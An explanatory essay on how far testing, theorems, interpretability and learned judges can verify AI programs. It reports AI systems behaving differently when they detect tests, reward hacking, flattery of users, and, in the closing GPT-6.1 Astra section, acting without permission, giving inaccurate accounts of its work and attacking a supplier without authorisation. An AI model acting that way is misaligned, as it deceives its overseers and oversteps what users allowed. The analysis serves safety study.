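The marker is an extreme case of a more general difficulty, in which a program behaves differently because something about a test gives it away. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a theorem. It has three assumptions:

- the tester observes the model in only finitely many situations;
- the model can respond to clues about whether this is a test;
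- there are two possible sets of underlying norms that lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation and to different behaviour elsewhere.

No test of this kind can determine which norms the model has. If two models with different norms choose each action with the same probability in every tested situation, they are equally likely to produce any given set of data, so no analysis of the data can tell them apart.

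The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which is close to the conclusion itself. The two rules for the circle also satisfy it, though neither can detect a test. The proof doesn't need the second assumption. Clues still matter, because a model that recognises tests could behave differently in a situation the tester has already tried, whereas a rule that differs only in untested situations can be caught by testing more situations.

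The theorem also doesn't establish how likely any of this is. It requires only that two such sets of norms are possible, not that training would ever produce the worse one. Santos-Grueiro writes that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result" and allows that other constraints could determine what a model does outside the test.

He also proves a more practical result, which limits how much behaviour can change between tests and real use. Let I be the information that everything the model observes gives it about whether it is being tested. Then the probability of any kind of action can differ between the two by at most

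√(2 × I),

with I measured in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69 of them). Suppose that a model's best guess about whether it is being tested is right 60% of the time. This is worth about 0.02 units, so the difference is at most 20 percentage points. We can check this directly. If the model misbehaves whenever it guesses "real use", it will misbehave in 60% of real uses and 40% of tests, and the tests will soon expose it. If tests look exactly like real use, I is zero and behaviour has to be the same in both. The difficulty is making them look the same, because every difference in the requests themselves also counts as a clue.

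One of the two demonstrations accompanying the theorem simulates an agent crossing a 10 by 10 grid with pools of lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in tests, but appear only half the time in real use. One agent avoids the lava regardless of the guardrails, while the other takes a dangerous short cut when there are few of them. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In real use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%. There were enough test runs to put the failure rate below 0.02% with 95% confidence, which was correct for test conditions.

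Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer REFUSE when its instructions said it was being evaluated and COMPLY when they said it was in real use. With the exact instructions from training, the model gave the intended answer to every new request. He then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and the model gave the intended answer in only 15.9% of 2,880 attempts. About two-thirds of the responses contained neither word.

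Santos-Grueiro built the difference into both demonstrations himself, so they show that such a model can exist but not that ordinary training would create one. He takes the result of the rewording as further evidence that tests are unreliable. The result could also encourage testers, because changing a few words revealed that something was wrong with the model, though not what was wrong. The model answered COMPLY only once in the 2,880 attempts, so a tester who didn't know the original wording would probably have missed the second behaviour. Santos-Grueiro suggests that testers also need evidence from inside the model, though Rice's theorem rules out a method of analysing programs that always works.

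### The preference for simple rules

A common reply to these arguments is that the alternatives are far-fetched. Infinitely many rules fit the first five numbers for the circle, but most are complicated formulas that no sensible search would return. In Schmidhuber's experiment, three examples were enough to find 100 weights because the search tried short programs first. If training a network also favours simple rules, the network may extend the examples as we intended, even though the examples don't rule out the alternatives.

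There is good evidence for such a preference. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis repeatedly gave a small network random parameters and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up again and again. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38, and if all of them were equally likely, the same one would practically never come up twice. The network was therefore biased towards simple functions even before any training.

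But the simplest rule that fits the examples may not be the one we want. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a photograph of a car or a truck in the other. The 0s always came with cars and the 1s with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the picture. The networks learned to use only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to about 50%, although the photographs still contained the answer. The preference for simplicity would have suited someone who wanted a digit reader, but it produced networks that couldn't tell cars from trucks.

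"Go to the far right" is likewise probably simpler for a network than "find the coin", which requires it to recognise a coin. Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for a similar explanation of their results with bad medical advice. To train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards general misbehaviour. General misbehaviour also fitted the examples better than the medicine-only behaviour did, for the same amount of change to the model's parameters. In that sense it was simpler, though a person would probably find "bad medical advice" the more obvious description of the examples.

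A rule that is short as a program may not be simple for a network. The parity of a hidden subset of the input bits can be computed with a one-line program, but gradient descent usually fails to find this rule when the subset is large. So we can't predict which rule a network will learn just by comparing the lengths of the candidate programs.

The preference for simplicity helps most when the intended rule is the simplest one the network can learn that fits all the examples. Engineers can bring this about by adding examples, such as levels with the coin in a different place, that rule out simpler wrong rules, but only those they have thought of. The preference also gives some reason to doubt that a network will behave well only in tests, because it would have to learn two behaviours and when to use each. That reason is weaker if the training examples reward telling the two situations apart,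 as they did for Betley's model with the marker.

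## Reading and verifying a program that was found by search

The two rules for counting the pieces of a circle give the same answers in five trials, but anyone who reads the programs can tell them apart, because one doubles a number and the other contains a longer formula. Engineers have the whole text of any program that a search returns, including every weight if the program is a network. That text determines what the program will do on every input, including those nobody has tried, so reading it could settle questions that no number of trials can, provided there is a way to work out the behaviour from the text.

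### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can read the text of every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has the property. A behavioural property is one that depends only on what a program outputs for each input. "Adds two numbers correctly" is behavioural, and "is under 1,000 characters long" isn't.

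The proof shows that such a checker would solve the halting problem. Suppose a program called CHECK could determine whether any given program adds correctly. To find out whether program X stops on input Y, we write a new program that takes two numbers, runs X on Y, discards the result, and then adds the two numbers. If X stops on Y, the new program adds correctly. If X runs for ever, the new program never reaches the addition. Running CHECK on the new program would therefore tell us whether X stops on Y, which no program can determine in every case. The same construction works for any property of a program's behaviour, provided that some program has the property and a program that never gives an output lacks it. If a program that never gives an output has the property, we use the opposite property instead.

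Calculators still add reliably. Their engineers needed only one program that adds and a reason to trust it, not a way to sort all possible programs into those that add and those that don't. The theorem rules out only a checker that works on any program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Many programming languages come with a checker that is sometimes wrong, because it rejects any program it can't show to be free of a certain kind of error. Programmers accept that it occasionally rejects a correct one.

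### Does the theorem apply to AI?

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that it does. They assume there is already a judge, a program that determines from an AI system's input and output whether the output is acceptable. Even then, no verifier can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs would pass. For any proposed verifier, someone could build a system that runs the verifier on the system's own code and produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned".

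Melo and colleagues don't conclude that aligned AI is impossible. An engineer can start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property. For example, one layer of an ordinary neural network always stops, and so does any finite stack of layers. If the input has L bits, someone could then run the judge on all 2^L inputs, but there are far too many even for small pictures. Melo and colleagues prefer to run the judge on each output as it is produced and replace any that fail with a harmless default.

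Loops break the guarantee, because a language model may keep writing forever, and an agent that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a built-in counter that forces the system into a final state. They suggest a limit of around 2^80 steps, which would take a very fast computer about two weeks.

Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system is certain to stop, its other properties become decidable. This is correct for inputs of a fixed size, but not for inputs of unlimited size. For example, a program could take a number n, run some machine for n steps, and output 1 if the machine has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program always stops, but a method for determining whether such programs ever output 1 would solve the halting problem. A bigger difficulty, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is writing the judge. If the task is to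 recognise a handwritten 7, a judge that could check every answer would already be the program we were looking for.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes an earlier argument of this kind. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI will harm people, because an AI could run some other program first and do harm only if that program stops. Fox develops a separate formalism for traits such as being contained or moral. He concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't in general rule out checking whether a machine has a given trait.

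A trait can fall outside the theorem if it isn't purely behavioural. Two chess programs might choose the same move in every position, one in a second and the other in a century, and we might call only the first intelligent. But a trait outside the theorem can still be undecidable. For example, no program can determine in every case whether a given program ever reaches line 50 of its own text, which isn't a behavioural property either, for much the same reason that the theorem holds. Fox's conclusion therefore rules out one proof of impossibility but doesn't provide a method of checking, and he accepts that for some traits a general check is impossible.

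### Catching violations and clearing programs

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks what evidence can establish about a program. He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who reads each one and decides whether it may run. One operation, "opening the safe", is forbidden. The gatekeeper's rules must be checkable, meaning every verdict comes with finite evidence a machine can verify.

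If a program opens the safe, the number of steps it takes to do so is evidence that anyone can check by running the program for that many steps. Evidence like this doesn't always exist for a program that never opens the safe. For example, suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10^18, so the program passes any test we could run in practice, but proving that it never opens the safe would require proving the conjecture. No set of checkable rules can identify every program that never opens the safe, because the rules could then also be used to identify every program that never stops, which is impossible.

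Other rules are harder still to check, because evidence can't confirm every case of compliance or every violation. For example, a rule might require a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. Two reports that agree so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, the program may not have finished writing it. A rule that every request must eventually get an answer has the same problem. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a property of visible behaviour only if a finite record of what the program has done is enough to establish it. He advises people who write rules to require visible actions, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else, instead of requiring that something never happens. This helps only if such an action can stand in for what they care about.

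However many rules we add, some programs that never open the safe will remain uncleared. For any sound set of rules, we can write a program that searches for evidence, under those rules, that it will never open the safe, and opens the safe if it finds any. Sound rules can't clear this program, because it would then open the safe. So the search never succeeds, and the program never opens the safe, but the rules can't show this. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was less than 1,000 characters longer than the checker that couldn't clear it.

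A time limit makes the question decidable. If only the first T steps matter, the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps in isolation. No method that is always right can be much faster, because a program could run the method on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts, making the prediction wrong whenever it arrives early enough for the program to act on it. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle we could check them completely, but a machine with m bits of memory has 2^m states, and a check might have to go through all of them.

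Pérez-Acle also measured how often the problem arises in programs that were not designed to cause it. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, a 32-step test missed about 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He concludes that the obstruction comes from programs written to defeat the gatekeeper and is rare in ordinary ones. This result may be less reassuring for programs found by search, because a search that discards every program that misbehaves within 128 steps can still select programs that misbehave later.

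The gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program. The Linux operating system uses such a list for small programs that extend its core. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that would have been harmless.

### Design and search

A program is easiest to verify when the programmer wrote it with the check in mind. For example, one method of sorting a list of numbers goes through them in turn and inserts each into its proper place among those already sorted. A single number is sorted, and inserting another in its proper place leaves a sorted list that is one longer, so the method works for lists of every length. A neural network trained to sort might pass a million trials, but they would not show what it does with a list longer than any of those tried.

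The insertion method comes from design, in which people repeatedly divide what they are building into parts that they can describe simply and accurately. A programmer who uses a database needs to know only which command stores a record and which retrieves it. Someone checking the whole can check each part against its description and then check that the descriptions fit together, without keeping everything in mind at once. Aviation authorities rely on descriptions of an aircraft's subsystems as well as on test flights.

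A search keeps whichever programs score well, and having parts that people can describe doesn't improve a program's score. The search therefore returns a program and its score, without the account of why it works that a design process would provide. An explanation added afterwards isn't equivalent, because people may choose one that sounds convincing over one that is true. Searching for programs and explanations together has the same weakness unless the test can distinguish true explanations from plausible but false ones.

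The contrast isn't absolute, because programmers also work by trial and error, and many write code that nobody can follow. Searches also sometimes return results that people can read. AlphaEvolve found a readable four-term formula for assigning jobs to machines because it searched through pieces of ordinary code. Evolution is a search too, and it produced bodies with separate organs, though biologists are still working out what some of the parts do.

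### Recovering the procedure from a network

If a trained network has learned a procedure, someone may be able to work out what it is. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues did this for a small transformer that adds numbers from 0 to 112 and starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

The network had learned to treat each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score that is approximately the sum of

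cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

over five values of k, which in the main network were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, the fraction is a whole number of turns, so all five cosines are 1 and the total is 5. For c = 38, they add up to about −2. The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network worse, while removing the others did no harm.

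Few programmers would have written this program, because the obvious one adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. We also can't find out what one network has learned by reading another. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design learned a different method from the same examples.

Understanding how a network works can also help prove how accurate it is. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. Running every input always proves the exact accuracy, but such a proof quickly becomes too long. The researchers used their understanding of the networks to write much shorter proofs, though with weaker guarantees. The guarantees were weaker because the researchers had to assume the worst wherever a network departed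 slightly from the simple procedure they had identified, and these allowances added up.

Also in 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues tried to automate the reading. They trained small networks on 62 simple tasks and tried to convert what the networks had learned into Python code, which worked for 32 of the tasks.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step method for converting small transformers into programs in RASP, a language whose operations match a transformer's, such as "find the earlier positions that hold this symbol" and "average what is there". The first step translates the whole network, and the translation is exact if a fixed scaling can replace the step that normalises the numbers between layers. But the program is enormous, because it has a separate variable for every path through the network.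 The second step removes each piece that makes little difference to the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations.

The method produced short programs, including one that finds the most common symbol by counting and one that checks brackets by tracking how many are open. It succeeded mainly on networks that still gave correct answers on inputs longer than those in training. Its failures on other networks suggest that those had no compact procedure to recover. Huang and colleagues accept a program if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. A proof about the program therefore doesn't carry over to the network, which may behave differently on up to 10% of inputs. An engineer could avoid this problem by using the program instead of the network.

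### How Claude adds

These networks are tiny and each do one thing. In 2025 Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model, made of units that tend to respond to recognisable things, and traced which units influenced the answer. They then altered the corresponding activity in the original model to check whether the answer changed as expected.

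The model was following two routes at once. One estimated that the total was somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a table entry for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. A total near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1.

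A model can add one way and describe another because it learned to add and to explain addition differently. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but it had to learn to add by whatever method reduced its errors. Like Polanyi's cyclist, who may be wrong about how he keeps his balance, it can have a skill and a mistaken account of it. So asking a system how it works is no substitute for examining its internal computation, even if the system isn't trying to mislead anyone.

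Reading a model this way is still slow and incomplete. The researchers wrote that their method gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a prompt of a few dozen words could take several hours. Knowing how the model adds 36 and 59 doesn't establish that it adds every pair of numbers correctly.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Engineers might not need to understand a network if they could calculate how often it will do something unacceptable. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC (unrelated to the ARC puzzles), is trying to calculate this without relying on trials. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the plan, illustrates the idea with the whole numbers up to 2^30. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to find the average score.

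Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimated average score of 40/1,000, or 0.04, which assumes that the numbers we haven't checked resemble those we have. ARC's alternative starts by assuming that the two scores are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. Under that assumption, we learn nothing about the other numbers from the 1,000 results, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. If we applied this rule to an AI system, its good behaviour on the inputs we tried would not raise our estimate of how well it behaves on the rest. The estimate can still be badly wrong if the starting assumption is wrong, in which case ARC would look for a further argument that corrects it.

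Suppose the input to a neuron in a neural network follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron passes on positive values and outputs 0 otherwise. We can calculate without running it that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random trials would typically be off by about 0.005. ARC's method calculates the average, the spread and further statistics of each layer's outputs, then uses them to calculate the same statistics for the next layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that this method is more efficient than sampling, in theory and in experiments, for simple networks with many neurons in each layer.

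Those networks had random weights, but training gives weights structure. ARC hopes to detect that structure and include it in the calculation, but the researcher admits that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. If the approach worked, it could estimate the rate of a failure that happens once in a billion uses, even if no one had ever seen it happen.

Cryptography suggests a limit to what we can learn by reading a finished program. Most cryptographers think programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that, given two programs of the same size and behaviour, nobody could feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. If a network's weights were scrambled that well, studying them would tell us almost nothing we couldn't learn by testing the network. Nobody has shown that ordinary training does this, but to handle the worst case, ARC plans to monitor the network throughout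 training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

### Demanding a proof

Engineers could require a proof for any program found by search, instead of trying to read it. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed this under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or that it will fail with at most some stated probability.

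The system can still come from a search, and nobody has to understand it. The verifier rejects everything that lacks a valid proof, including many safe systems, so Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle. Pérez-Acle shows that this kind of checkable list is possible.

Researchers have proved some properties of small neural networks. In 2017, for example, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford checked properties of experimental networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons that could be on or off, which gives up to 2^300 combinations, but their method avoided considering most of them. They proved, for instance, that within a stated range of conditions a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found counterexamples to some of the other properties.

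That proof was possible because the researchers could state the property in terms of the network's five inputs, which included the distance and speed of the other aircraft. A network connected to a camera receives only pixels. To prove that it always brakes for pedestrians, someone would first have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

The world model poses a similar problem. Proving that a drug designed by AI will harm nobody would require a mathematical model of the human body that we don't have. Even a model of a computer can leave out something important. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let one program read another's secrets through differences in timing. A proof based on a description of the processor that ignored timing would have missed them. Supporters can reply that a proof at least puts every assumption in writing, where others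 can challenge it, and that AI systems may soon do most of the model building and proof finding. However, checking a proof doesn't show whether its model matches the world.

### Would a transparent learner stay readable?

Some researchers would rather avoid opaque programs, and in 2019 the statistician and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that many important decisions don't require them. One of her examples is a model that uses three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use. However, its inputs are already concepts that people have, and nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for recognising a pedestrian from pixels.

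The algorithms that train language models are already fairly short, but the models they produce are hard to read. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have complained that today's systems consist of "giant inscrutable matrices" and called for something more readable. For general intelligence, the hope is a learning algorithm that is short, elegant and fully understood. But if the system has to learn for itself that a glass of water should be carried upright, and every other fact of this kind, only the learning algorithm will be readable. Writing such facts in by hand would repeat Cyc's approach.

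The 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* concludes that the difficulty of interpreting these programs comes from their subject matter. Any system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent much of what people write about, and the essay predicts that it would be just as hard to interpret at first, whatever it was made of. Matrices may be the easiest material to study among those known to work, since we can copy them, read every number and rerun any step, which nobody can do with a brain. The essay adds that researchers had already changed single facts in a language model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, though they could explain only a tiny fraction of its weights.

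In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth supports a similar view with a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can define a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of the prediction. A program that generates this sequence needs only the predictor's text and a few extra instructions. So every predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself, and a predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must itself be roughly n bits long. Wyeth expects that even an elegant learner would come to resemble noise as it learned and modified itself, and he doubts that starting as a short program would make it any safer.

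The theorem establishes less than this. It requires success on every sequence up to a given complexity, including those designed to defeat the predictor, and real-world sequences may be easier to predict. It also concerns only the program's length, and a long program isn't necessarily unreadable. An encyclopedia is far too long to memorise, but readers can look up an entry and check it. A learner that stored its knowledge in separate, labelled entries might be just as easy to consult. Nobody has built one that comes close to the abilities of today's language models, and labelling the entries would be difficult because a concept that the system discovers and its designers lack has no existing name.

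A more modest proposal would leave the system's knowledge opaque and make only its goals readable. If the goals fit on one page, people could check them without understanding the rest. Current language models store both in the same weights. Even if a system stored them separately, the goals would refer to things in the world, and the system would interpret those references through concepts it had learned. To check the instruction "don't injure people", someone would still have to find out what the system treats as a person and an injury, and compare that with what people mean in situations that haven't come up yet.

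## Behaviours with neither a procedure nor a reliable test

AI companies want their systems to avoid injuring people, to be helpful and honest, and to do only what users have authorised. These behaviours are easy to state, but nobody has a procedure for any of them or can write code that tests for them completely.

Staying within what a person has authorised is one such behaviour. A computer can enforce a list of permissions, such as which folders an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) may open, but people don't state most of what they permit. If a programmer asks an agent to make a program pass a failing test, they expect it to edit the faulty function and probably won't mind if it installs a missing library, but they will object if it deletes the test or uses a colleague's password that it found in a file. A list of forbidden actions would always leave something out. Yet when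 the programmer sees what the agent did, they can usually tell whether it went too far.

Engineers try to turn this ability to recognise good behaviour into a test. They collect people's judgements, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions to score new behaviour.

### Learning a test from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips this way. One neural network controlled the robot and another was the judge. Three processes ran at the same time:

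1. The controller moved the robot, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to get higher scores from the judge.
2. The system showed a person pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, called them equally good, or said that they couldn't compare them.
3. The judge adjusted its scores to predict the person's choices.

Long before the robot manages a flip, the person can help by choosing the clip in which it tips slightly further backwards. The search needs this credit for partial progress.

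The judge scores every moment of a clip. If A is the total for the first clip and B the total for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

e^A / (e^A + e^B),

where e is about 2.718. With A = 2 and B = 1, this comes to 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second. Gradient descent then raises the score of the clip they preferred and lowers the other, with a bigger change when the choice was a surprise. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that the judge wouldn't take every slip seriously.

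After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. Each comparison had four possible answers and so carried at most 2 bits of information. The person therefore supplied at most 1,800 bits, far fewer than the 480,000 bits in LeNet-5's parameters. The rest of the information came from the simulator and from a great many attempts that no person watched.

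The researchers gave the feedback on backflips themselves, and they thought it unclear how anyone could write a suitable score by hand. Someone later wrote one, and *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) compares its method with training on that score. So the backflip shows that comparisons can save people from writing a test that is possible to write, whereas nobody has a similar formula for helpfulness.

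The judge also has to keep learning while the controller improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The judge had learned from clips of beginners' play, so it had little basis for rating better play. Asking for comparisons throughout training corrects such mistakes, as long as people can see them. People missed the mistake in another OpenAI experiment from 2017, where a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people watching.

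### Where learned judges break down

The same method works for language models, with people comparing two answers to a request. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a search optimizes hard for such a judge's score. Asking people enough questions would have cost too much, so they used a large judge with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller judges on the labels. They then selected answers that a small judge scored highly and checked them with the large one.

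The simplest way to select is to have the model write n answers and keep the small judge's favourite. As n grew, the large judge's score rose at first and then fell, even though the small judge's score kept rising. The large judge's score followed

R = d × (α − β × d),

where R is the gain over an unselected answer and d measures how far selection has moved the model's behaviour from where it started. (The square of d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The numbers α and β depend on the small judge. The gain peaks at d = α / (2 × β), and at twice that distance it is back to zero. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of 2.4, and keeping the best of 60,000 gives 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

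As with reward hacking of coded tests, strong selection favours answers that the small judge overrates, so the true score falls instead of levelling off. This wouldn't happen if the judge's score were the true score plus independent, bell-shaped noise with the same spread as the true scores. Half of every apparent gain would then be real, and more selection would always help a little.

Larger judges and more comparisons gave better results, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate judge, can overshoot in much the same way.

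More comparisons help surprisingly slowly, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Suppose that the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2 × M answers and reveal nothing about any others, so even a perfect judge can do no better than choose the best of those. On average, that answer is at most about

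√(2 × ln(2 × M))

standard deviations better than a typical one. This comes to 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. So 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by 37%, and doubling the first figure would take about a trillion.

In their experiments, which covered the same range, the best true score they could reach grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. The theory also implies that the number of answers to choose from should grow only in proportion to the number of comparisons, because choosing from more than that risks picking answers the judge has scored too highly. The theory doesn't cover comparisons that people make while the behaviour is still improving during training, as in the backflip experiment.

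Both studies used a model in place of people, so they measured how well one model copies another. In an incident with real users in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had started to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

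### Putting the principles in writing

A comparison shows which answer somebody preferred but not why. Companies therefore also write down the behaviour they want and use the text in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec.

Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 with a list of short principles. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, rewrites it, and then trains on the revised version. Next, the model compares pairs of answers according to the principles. The method still uses a learned judge, but the judge learns from these comparisons instead of comparisons made by people.

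In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that explains the company's reasons. Anthropic writes that models can use good judgement in new situations only if they understand why it wants certain behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that the model still uses the principles to criticise and revise its own responses. The constitution also contains a few absolute rules, such as the ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

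Lawyers would recognise this mixture of rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. Anyone with a radar gun can check the rule, but 50 kilometres an hour may be too fast in fog and too slow for an ambulance. The standard covers both cases but leaves somebody else to decide what is reasonable. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* presents a legal reading of the constitution as mostly standards. A rule is close to a procedure, so companies can use one where exceptions are rare and mistakes would be terrible. Elsewhere they rely on the model to fill in what they couldn't write.

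The Model Spec is also a mixture, with some rules that no user can override and many defaults that users can change. OpenAI describes it as a target to train towards and measure against, not a claim about how its models already behave. In a method OpenAI published in December 2024, a model answers requests that include the relevant safety policy and reasons about how the policy applies. A second model grades the results, and here too the grader can make mistakes. OpenAI then trains the first model on the best results with the policy removed from the requests, so the model has to learn the policy instead of looking it up.

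OpenAI has measured how well its models comply with the Model Spec as a whole. GPT-4o scored 72% and o3 scored 80%. GPT-5 scored 82% in its fast version and 89% in the version that reasons before answering. Among later models, the fast GPT-5.3 scored 84% and the reasoning GPT-5.4 scored 87%, so most of the improvement came with GPT-5. These percentages depend on which situations OpenAI chose to test, and they don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use.

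An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. A model could score 87% overall and do well on nearly everything, but do badly at staying within what users have authorised. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers report results for each behaviour in their written principles, or explain why they haven't tested it.

### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had worked on this behaviour. When it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its research vice-president Amelia Glaese said the company had taken particular care to teach the model to "stay in bounds of what the user intended" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI also claimed that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

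Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

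It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The two aims conflict because a software bug and a missing permission can both stop an agent from finishing, but the user wants it to work around only the bug. Having the agent ask before every step would be safe, but would make it nearly useless.

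OpenAI plans to find the cause of the deceptive behaviour and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This requires a judge that can recognise the correct behaviour. If the judge relies on the model's own reports, training could reward better reports instead of better conduct. A judge with complete records of the model's actions would avoid this problem, but it would still have to work out what the user had implicitly allowed.

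The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had meanwhile found similar problems in GPT-6 Astra. It ran simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often the model attacked a software supplier without authorisation. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's claim of improvement may still be true of its own tests, because a model can get better in most situations and worse in this one. The institute tested without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

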